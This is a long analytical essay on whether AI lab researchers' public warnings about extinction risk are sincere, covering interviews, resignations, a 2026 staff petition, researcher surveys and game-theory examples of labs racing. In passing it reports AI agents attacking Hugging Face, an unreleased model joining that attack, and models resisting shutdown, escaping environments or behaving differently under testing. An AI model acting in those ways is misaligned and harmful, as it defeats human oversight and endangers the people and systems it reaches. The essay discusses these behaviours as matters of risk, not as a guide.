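The journalist Jasmine Sun has gathered private opinion more systematically, through hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs about how they saw AI and its effects. Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her for a podcast on 4 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so September's alarm can't have influenced what the researchers had told her. Sun also asked them what advice they would give to an ordinary 17-year-old with middling grades. Almost all of them said they had no idea, that it was a frightening time, and that there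 wouldn't be many jobs left.

The researchers Sun interviewed were plainly pessimistic even in private. But the "quiet consensus" she found was about mass job losses within a few years, and only some of them thought the technology might kill everyone. A few influential people she met in AI circles didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge, and one was more worried that "the monkeys", by which he meant people, would still be running things. She doesn't think this view is common inside the labs. Her interviews support the claim that insiders privately expect enormous disruption, but give much less support to Coxon's broader statement that "the people building AI" expect possible extinction.

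Sun also says that "doomer" has become about the lowest-status thing a person can be in Silicon Valley, and that ambitious young people avoid work that might earn them the label. Anyone who admits to fearing extinction there is probably not doing it to be liked. A critic could answer that safety teams have their own standards, and that a researcher on one might win respect by sounding grave. Sun thinks technical safety work is better protected from the stigma, and Palisade's series over-represents safety staff.

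Private conversations can't rule out the theory that the industry believes its own myth, either, since believers would repeat the myth to each other. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing, which she attributes to their experience of covering cryptocurrency. She checks whether academics, officials of both parties and independent experts agree with the companies.

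### Independence

Geoffrey Hinton has no lab salary to protect. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of a technology he helped invent, as Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* recalls. His estimate of the risk, 10% to 20%, is similar to that of Nanda, who still works at Google. If pay were producing the fear, one would expect people to become less afraid once the pay stopped.

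Turner is a useful case because he resigned from DeepMind in anger over a different issue, its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he nevertheless thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, and he went on the programme to argue against its host's more pessimistic view. Neither a grudge against Google nor a wish to protect its reputation easily explains his 25% estimate of P(doom), because someone with a grudge who wanted to frighten people would probably have left out the progress in alignment, and someone protecting the company would not have resigned in public.

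Other former insiders are less independent than they look. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, although he says he speaks only for himself. Geoffrey Irving repeated his coin-toss estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), a few days after the videos came out. He too has a professional stake, since his nonprofit works on AI.

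A critic will say that salary is not the only thing that can bias a person. Hinton spent years at Google, and his reputation rests on the importance of the field. He also still works with people from the labs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a recent paper that Hinton wrote with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. People who trained together, read the same arguments and write papers together can easily share a mistake. This is a serious objection to counting Hinton, Christiano and Irving as three separate confirmations that the danger is real.

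It is a much weaker objection to their sincerity, since people who share a mistake can still sincerely believe it. Hinton can't know what Nanda or Phuong privately thinks, but he and Turner show that people with similar knowledge hold this fear without a lab paying them to, so nobody needs a special explanation when a lab employee says the same. In the earlier example, this gives the suspicious viewer a reason to start above 10%.

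### Faces and voices

A clip of Mary Phuong, her face trembling as she talks, moved some viewers more than an argument would have. But people are poor at detecting lies from how a speaker looks and sounds. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell truths from lies without special equipment or background information. They were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

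They were also inclined to believe people, accepting 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. The likelihood ratio for "she seemed honest to me" is therefore 0.61 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.15. That would move an undecided viewer from 50% to between 53% and 54%, almost exactly as far as the bare denial did with the invented figures. Most of the judges in such studies were watching strangers, as Palisade's viewers are.

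Those studies may average over many dull performances, and a trembling face may be a rarer and stronger cue. But even if Phuong's distress is real, a viewer can't tell its cause from the video. She may be frightened of extinction, nervous in front of a camera, or worried about what her employer will think.

Unlike Phuong, who trembled, Irving was composed. Punto Informatico wrote that he gave his estimate as calmly as someone discussing the weather, and found this chilling. Viewers who take both her trembling and his composure as proof of sincerity would have believed them however they behaved.

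## Why people who fear extinction stay at the labs

The strongest objection to the speakers' sincerity is that anyone who feared extinction from AI would stop working for the companies building it. Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe still work for companies whose technology they say is very dangerous. Punto Informatico compares watching the series to hearing a pilot announce that the plane has about an even chance of arriving, then start the engines anyway.

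### The argument from conduct

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab believes that AI could well kill everyone. The objection then has four premises:

1. She must believe that her own work makes this more likely.
2. She must believe that nothing her work could achieve is worth the added risk.
3. Anyone who believed both of these things would quit.
4. She hasn't quit.

It follows that she doesn't really believe AI could well kill everyone. The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that she still has the job, so anyone defending her sincerity has to reject one of the first three premises.

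| Reason for staying | Premise it contradicts |
|---|---|
| My work lowers the risk | Her work makes extinction more likely |
| Nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it | Her work makes extinction more likely |
| If we stop, somebody worse will get there first | Her work makes extinction more likely |
| The benefits outweigh the danger | Nothing her work could achieve is worth the risk |
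| I ought to leave but can't bring myself to | Anyone who believed both things would quit |

The first two premises are about what she believes, so she can be sincere even if she is wrong to think that her work makes people safer. If she is wrong, she may be doing a great deal of harm.

### "My work lowers the risk"

Nanda says he stays because his work directly reduces the risk. He added that the companies won't stop building these systems if he leaves. The second remark is a weak defense, since an employee of any harmful business could say the same. It can even weaken his case for staying, because if Google DeepMind could easily find an equally good replacement, his staying would also achieve little.

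His main claim is more substantial. When 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, interviewed him in 2025, he was running DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out why AI models do what they do. (The interviewer also mentioned that Nanda had worked at Anthropic. SMARTmania missed this when it called Jeffrey Ladish the only speaker from that company.)

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against jobs like Nanda's. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models can help a company turn more general systems into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Nanda accepts part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities a bit is probably bad safety work, because its purpose is to make models do what people want, and customers will pay for that. But he thinks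 some research helps safety more than it helps capabilities. He and his critics disagree about which effect is larger, and he could be wrong about that without lying about his fear.

People who make the models more capable can't use his answer so easily. One of them, an Anthropic employee, took part in *safety researchers should take public stance*, a 2025 online discussion between lab staff and their critics. He called humanity's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be a substantial improvement. But he thought his own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, though he counted the acceleration it caused as a harm. He wrote that he would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same and he weren't playing against "defect-bot", a player that always betrays its partner.

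### The other reasons for staying

Down To Earth gives three reasons that labs that fear extinction keep building. One is that people can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, just as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft without sending it to space. OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment", releasing each model and learning from its problems. The article compares this to walking as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like.

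Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, only partly supports this reason. Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. But he called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers already have plenty to study, and the need to study dangerous systems is a poor reason to hurry to build the next model.

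Another reason people stay is that they think the benefits outweigh the danger. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An OpenAI employee in the 2025 discussion opposed a pause partly because it would deprive people of such benefits, although he thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny.

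Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% or more needs a stronger argument for staying. Wolajacy (2026) offers one in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, claiming that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. Most people who want a pause don't want it to be permanent, though, and getting a cure two years late is much less bad than never getting it. Wolajacy answers that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably scare investors away and be very hard to reverse. The argument depends on that forecast, and it doesn't address whether a few companies have the right to take such a gamble for everyone else.

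The third reason people stay is the race between labs. Anthropic has said that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, repeats the remark. This reason can be sincere, but several labs use it about each other, and they can't all be the most responsible one.

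### The people who left

Ladish had much the same fear but left Anthropic, because he wants government oversight, which a security specialist can't provide from inside a company. Jacob Coxon resigned too. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Jon Benton had also quit Anthropic shortly before, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

Amodei wrote of AI progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Alex Turner doubts that colleagues who stay at Google DeepMind to steer the company are able to do so. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he asks, "What steering?" He had sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for limits on military use of Google's AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. A few weeks later Google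 signed the Pentagon deal that led him to resign. He says Google made no binding concessions to employees with ethical concerns.

His experience is a warning to anyone who counts on influencing a company from the inside. But it concerned weapons and surveillance, where the company had a customer waiting. A safety researcher who finds that a model deceives its users may have more success, because the company wants to fix that too. She would have less reason to expect success if the fix meant giving up a release.

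Resignations can also give the people who stay more influence. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. That fear depends on some employees leaving. Those who stay also give up some candour to keep their access. A DeepMind researcher in the 2025 discussion said that staff who embarrass the company in the media would probably lose permission to speak to it, so audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind.

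### What the companies did in September

A chief executive can't claim as easily as an employee that resigning would change little, so the companies' conduct is better evidence of whether the fear of extinction is sincere.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace because he worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

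Sam Altman agreed with Amodei in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. Elon Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei.

Both companies still launched new models that month, according to The Jerusalem Post, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. The launches were consistent with what the companies had promised, because Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was the evaluators, who can check whether a company is slowing down but don't slow it down. The other steps needed cooperation from rivals and governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's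 Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Amodei also promised that developers would lose no commercial advantage through coordinated pacing. That may make it easier to persuade them, but it makes his proposal weak evidence of his fear. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a self-interested reason for the proposal, which is that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei could have that motive and still be sincere. Alberto thinks he is mostly honest, since he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it.

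Wiblin describes conduct by Anthropic that is harder to reconcile with the essay. The company had been circulating a draft federal law that would let the government stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. Orders would expire after 45 days. Wiblin says it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would be enough to get one. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reason to fear that a hostile administration would misuse such a power. Even so, a company that wanted somebody to be able to stop the race would presumably have proposed a power that was easier to use.

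In an October essay for *Time*, Irving wrote that it was time to pause, because people can't expect to settle the main disagreements about AI's dangers before it is too late to change course. Irving thinks the labs exaggerate their need for coordination and could simply stop.

### How two frightened labs can both race

A small example shows why fear alone might not stop a lab, and what Irving's objection changes. All the figures are invented. Two labs each choose to race or pause. Humanity's chance of survival is 90% if both pause, 80% if only one races and 70% if both race. Each lab's leaders value extinction at 0, a future in which their own lab wins at 100, one in which the rival wins at 50, and one in which neither gets clearly ahead at 80. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the future gives these scores, with Lab A's first:

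| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 72, 72 | 40, 80 |
| **Lab A races** | 80, 40 | 56, 56 |

Lab A does better by racing whether Lab B pauses (80 instead of 72) or races (56 instead of 40). Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and score 56, although both would prefer the 72 they would get if both paused. They race even though their leaders sincerely expect a 30% chance that everyone dies. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs describe the same situation when they say they need coordination.

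In the table, each lab chooses once and cannot reverse that choice. Irving (2026) rejects this assumption in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. He proposes that one lab stop its frontier training, say so publicly, and resume if the others don't follow. The lab would set the terms of its pause and move researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, so it could keep earning money.

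Suppose that if an attempt fails, Lab A loses 2 points and Lab B gains 2. If Lab B keeps racing, Lab A resumes and scores 54, instead of the 40 it would get by pausing for good. A permanent pause is better for Lab A than racing from the start only if it thinks Lab B is more than 50% likely to follow. For Irving's temporary pause, the threshold is about 11%. The temporary pause also changes Lab B's incentives, because Lab B can no longer get 80 by racing while Lab A stands still. It gets 58 if it keeps racing and 72 if it follows.

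Each lab would still be tempted to cheat once both had paused, and Amodei's evaluators could help with that. Lab A would also have to judge whether Lab B was really following. Irving warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, and he uses this to argue that a promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a pause. His plan could fail for a similar reason. A third lab, or one in China, would complicate it further. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. But the example shows that a lab can't justify racing just by pointing out that a permanent pause on its own would be foolish.

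Each lab's choice also depends heavily on the value of 50 it assigns to a future its rival controls. If Lab A's leaders raised that figure above 70, they would do better to pause even while Lab B raced. Daniel Kokotajlo says senior people at the labs have convinced themselves they are the good guys. If he is right, they are misjudging how they compare with their rivals, and they could do that even while terrified of AI.

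### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A researcher who warns of extinction but stays at a lab may be insincere. There are at least three other explanations, and each would tend to lead to different behavior.

| Explanation | What she thinks | Conduct that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The danger is negligible | She drops the warning whenever it becomes expensive |
| Self-deception | The danger is real, and a convenient argument excuses her | She finds a new reason to stay whenever an old one fails |
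| Weakness of will | She ought to act | She sets a limit, crosses it and admits that she shouldn't have |
| Honest disagreement | Staying is the best way to reduce the danger | She says in advance what would make her leave, and leaves if it happens |

In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an attitude that looks like self-deception. He thinks Anthropic takes safety more seriously than other labs, but his impression from conversations is that people there believe the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. It could be better run, but the belief becomes suspicious if none of the company's own incidents ever weakens it.

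The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model required caution, then shifted them as competition grew. This resembles weakness of will, though a company might change a threshold because it learned that the old one measured the wrong thing. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies explained such changes before a model reached the threshold.

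In the 2025 discussion, the DeepMind researcher said that a ban on superintelligence was politically hopeless and that campaigning for one would lose him influence he could use better. He wrote that readers were welcome to find his lack of sacrifice suspicious, but that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis". One critic replied that alignment researchers who can't say publicly that the race should stop are helping the labs look respectable. That is a serious criticism, but it is about the effects of his choice rather than his sincerity.

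The Anthropic employee who mentioned "defect-bot" left himself more open to criticism, because he named a condition for quitting, which was that large numbers of staff at rival labs felt as he did and would act on it. In September 2026 staff at those labs publicly shared his alarm, and their bosses endorsed a slower pace. Posts on X can't show that his condition was met, but if large numbers of those staff began to act and he stayed anyway, his explanation would be much less convincing.

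### The shares

Money is the most obvious self-interested reason to stay. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of getting through this alive, and that he expected many colleagues would too. He insisted that they were scared and that this wasn't clever marketing. Zeteo asked whether they would really give up their equity when Anthropic's stock market listing brought in billions.

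Nobody can offer Thomas that exact trade, so he risked nothing by accepting it. He could do something similar by giving shares to people working to reduce the danger. Keeping the shares doesn't show that he is pretending, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% still sees a 90% chance of needing retirement savings.

An employee's shares in her lab are a better reason to doubt her argument for staying than to doubt her fear. If her wealth depends on the lab, she has a strong incentive to believe that her work there makes the world safer, and she may not notice how it affects her judgment. But if she stays for the influence and gives most of her shares away, greed is a poor explanation for her staying.

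## How many insiders share the fear, and what their belief proves

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how likely frontier lab staff think extinction is. The nearest attempt is an anonymous questionnaire run by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that works on employee protections in AI. It is open to staff at six companies, but it covers raising concerns and the barriers to speaking up. For now, the best evidence about the labs is a petition and what employees say about their colleagues, and the only large survey on extinction covers the wider research field.

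### The July petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who signed the statement, reprinted it in full in his newsletter (Clark, in *Import AI 467*). The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on how to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research through technology and governance.

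The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the petition. The signers wanted governments to prepare ways of coordinating later, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out at the time, and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought extinction was impossible could have signed because they worried that rapid automation might bring a wave of hacking.

Signing was also fairly safe. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. An employee who signs a petition that her chief executive has also signed risks little, so her signature is weak evidence of how frightened she is.

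A first-day copy of the public signatory list has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The list includes Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later put it at roughly 1,400. Calculating what share of employees are worried would require knowing how many saw the petition and why the others didn't sign.

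Seventy of the first signers left comments, which show that people with very different views could agree to the wording. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet and just wanted the option of slowing down. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be planned.

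The petition therefore shows that well over a thousand lab employees think loss of control is a serious enough possibility to prepare for, though it can't tell us how many of them expect anyone to die.

### Coxon's contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic

Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. In the same thread, he said that many people at OpenAI didn't grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic did. If he is right, the fear is less widespread in the industry than his phrase "the people building AI" suggests.

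He is one of the few people who can compare the two labs from experience, though he spent only four months at Anthropic. Many more Anthropic employees signed the petition, which is consistent with his account, but could also be because they shared the link more.

OpenAI's leadership doesn't fit the contrast very well. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and describes an "existential debate" inside the company. Coxon had only said "many", so one worried chief scientist doesn't refute him. According to TechSpot, Coxon also said that senior employees were more concerned.

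Senior staff may be more afraid because of what they have learned on the job, or because they were already afraid when they joined. They tend to have joined earlier, when the field was smaller and fear of superintelligence was part of the reason for founding these labs.

Coxon told the BBC, in an interview reported by Business Today, that some of his colleagues were considering buying land because they were so scared of instability. This is stronger evidence that they expect upheaval than that they expect extinction, since land would be useless if everyone died. Similarly, the common fear in Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews was of mass job losses.

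### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% (2,052) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

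AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions, and 1,489 people answered one of them. Of those, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers who fear AI may have been more willing to answer the AI Impacts survey about its future, which would make the fear look more common than it is. Suppose 35% of the researchers invited are worried, and 16% of the worried reply but only 8% of the rest do. Every 1,000 invitations would then bring 56 replies from worried researchers and 52 from the others, so about 52% of respondents would be worried rather than 35%. The overall response rate would be about 11%, which is close to the real one.

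Worried researchers could also have been less likely to reply. If 68% of researchers were worried but only 8% of them replied, perhaps because they found the subject upsetting or the survey pointless, while 16% of the rest replied, worried people would again make up about 52% of respondents. These reply rates are invented, but they show that a result of 51% could come from a true figure of about a third or about two thirds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The effect on the extinction figure is unclear, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may both hope for more from it and fear it more.

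Even so, a survey that chooses whom to invite is much better than one that takes whoever turns up. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience almost the same extinction question beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50%, ten times the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The Harvard wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but a lot of the gap probably comes from who goes to an event about existential risk.

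Critics have also objected to the question itself, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* did with the 2023 round. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may write 5% or 10% because those are the first small round numbers that come to mind. AI Impacts thinks people underestimate how robust its survey is, and published a *FAQ* on the method in response. But wording does affect answers elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but a gap of 56 years is hard to explain if people hold firm views about either.

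Respondents were also more worried about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These answers suggest that many of the 51% don't live with the dread that Palisade's interviewees describe, though a person can, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

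They also disagreed about speed. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than the current pace and 34% chose slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 another survey had found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The events of the summer may have changed minds, but that survey also asked different people a different question, which could account for some of the increase.

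The AI Impacts survey provides little direct evidence about the labs, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences it drew from, and AI Impacts thinks it under-represents their staff. It is more useful for comparing Hubinger's claim with the typical answer in the field. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is much more extreme than the survey's median of 10%, although the numbers look similar. Hubinger was talking about AI killing all humans within ten years, while the researchers had no deadline and could count a future in which people survive without power.

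*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a broader panel of 272 international experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Catastrophic meant something much smaller than extinction, something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

The view that AI might destroy humanity is common among researchers who aren't paid by the labs, so it is hard to dismiss as something the labs invented. The more specific view that this could happen within a few years is common among the insiders who speak up, but how common it is among their colleagues is unknown.

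### What insiders know

A sincere belief is evidence for other people only if the believer has some way of knowing. A lab employee might know about a frightening experiment that nobody outside the lab has heard of. Her fear would then be worth taking seriously even if she couldn't explain it.

Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tried to estimate how useful such private knowledge is. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, gives Buck's median guess that access to a lab's private information is about as useful for making AI safer as knowing now what Buck would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months. Lab employees whom Buck asked gave similar estimates. Buck already talks to lab staff all the time, so an ordinary viewer of Palisade's videos is further behind the insiders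 than Buck is.

Buck and Anders think insiders' most important advantage is knowing how companies train current models to behave, what goes wrong and how they fix it. Insiders can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misbehaviour, and whether they would make good decisions under pressure. Their second advantage is knowing early what new models can do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for longer, but competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Knowing secret technical tricks matters least, because most of what anyone knows about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on them.

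They also report that inside information had moderately changed some employees' views on misalignment risk, while others said it had made little difference. If the labs were hiding proof that AI will kill everyone, the people who had seen it would probably have reacted more strongly.

The estimate may already be too low. Buck and Anders wrote while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. They predicted that insiders' advantage would grow if AI began speeding up the labs' own research, because a company with a clear lead has less reason to release its best model. Since then, an unreleased model has taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has said it is holding back a more powerful system. The same alarm from an insider could deserve more weight in 2027 than in early 2026.

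### "Your AC guy"

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, criticized the press for consulting Coxon about extinction, writing on X that it was like "asking your AC guy about climate change". An air-conditioning engineer works with technology that affects the climate, but his job doesn't teach him how the climate works.

The comparison is partly fair to Coxon. He trained models for a living, which makes him a good witness to how quickly they are improving, but not an authority on whether humanity would survive a superintelligence. Emily Bender raised a similar objection to how reporters chose their experts.

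But people worried about climate change can ask a climate scientist. The nearest equivalents here are researchers who study how AI systems misbehave and how to control them, such as Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving. Many of them agree with Coxon, and Delangue's joke doesn't apply to them. Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals for slowing down, so he evidently doesn't think the whole problem is imaginary.

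Alignment researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction deserve less confidence than climate projections. Climate scientists have long temperature records, and anyone can check their old predictions against what happened. Alignment researchers have never observed a superintelligence and have no record of predicting what one would do. Their views still deserve attention, because they have thought about the question for longer than other people and have tested weaker systems.

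### Shared reading and hiring

Another objection is that lab staff share their fear because they read the same books, go to the same parties and learn the arguments from each other. If so, a hundred frightened employees may all be repeating one argument. An outsider who counted them would learn how persuasive the argument is among people like that, but not how good it is.

The insiders' estimates vary, which suggests that they aren't simply copying a number. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists Hubinger's and Irving's figures alongside a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumes that governments don't regulate and the labs don't coordinate a slowdown. The different time spans and conditions may explain some of the variation.

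But this independence also makes their estimates weaker as expert evidence. All three have worked at frontier labs and know the same published research. If that knowledge settled the question, their estimates ought to be closer together. Much of each estimate must come from personal judgment about things no lab can measure, such as how governments would react, and outsiders have no particular reason to defer to an engineer on those.

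People who share an argument can still be right. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and patients usually trust them because everyone can see whether treatments work, and the textbooks change as a result. No one can test the prediction of extinction that way in advance, but researchers can test some steps in the argument, such as whether models resist shutdown or behave differently when they think they are being tested. People outside the researchers' social circle can repeat those experiments.

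Hiring makes the problem worse because Anthropic attracts people who already take extinction seriously. Widespread fear among its staff may show only that it recruited successfully. The early warnings from Shane Legg and Altman help to show that the founders were sincere, but they came too early to be based on anything either man saw inside a lab that built modern language models.

The best reply would be evidence that people with no previous fear became afraid because of what they saw at work. Some of the petition comments come close. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had stopped writing code by hand within the previous year. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the speed of progress still came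 as a surprise after a decade in AI.

These first-hand observations are all about the speed of AI progress, and neither the parties nor the hiring policy can easily explain them away. Working at a lab seems to teach people that AI is improving very quickly, but the conclusion that it will kill everyone still rests on arguments that anyone can read.

Outsiders can check some of the claims about speed too. Clark describes a test in which researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both for lack of original ideas, although the engineering was competent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the result is dated because Anthropic has since replaced that model. But anyone can repeat the test on a newer model without trusting a lab employee.

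### How far an outsider should move

An estimate of extinction combines several guesses, and insiders are much better placed to make some of these guesses than the rest. An outsider can therefore accept some of a sincere insider's guesses without accepting them all. Each row in this invented example assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| Step | Insider | Outsider before | Outsider after |
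|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence within ten years | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| People permanently lose control of it | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Everyone dies as a result | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| All three | 12% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

On the first step, the outsider moves most of the way towards the insiders' view, because insiders use the newest models and watch them speed up research. Past forecasts also support this move. In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 they had moved that date up to 2042. People at the labs had mostly expected faster progress, and the rest of the field has been moving towards their view.

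The insiders' belief changes an outsider's view of loss of control only a little. Insiders know more about how safety training fails in present models, but the main arguments about superintelligence are public, and the outsider has presumably already weighed them. The insiders' belief doesn't change the outsider's view of the last step, from loss of control to extinction, because that step depends on biology, weapons and politics, where a lab job gives almost no advantage.

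The result is 1.5%, an eighth of the insider's figure but more than seven times the outsider's earlier estimate. Someone who already accepted that superintelligence was close would change their estimate much less, because the insider's belief would give them little new information.

Insiders deserve the most trust on questions about their own companies, such as whether managers ignored a failed safety test or whether an unreleased model broke out of its environment. An employee who was present can know the answer, and her sincere report could reasonably change an outsider's mind completely. An insider's account of an unpublished experiment in which researchers tried hard to correct a model and failed could also justify a bigger change in the second row of the table.
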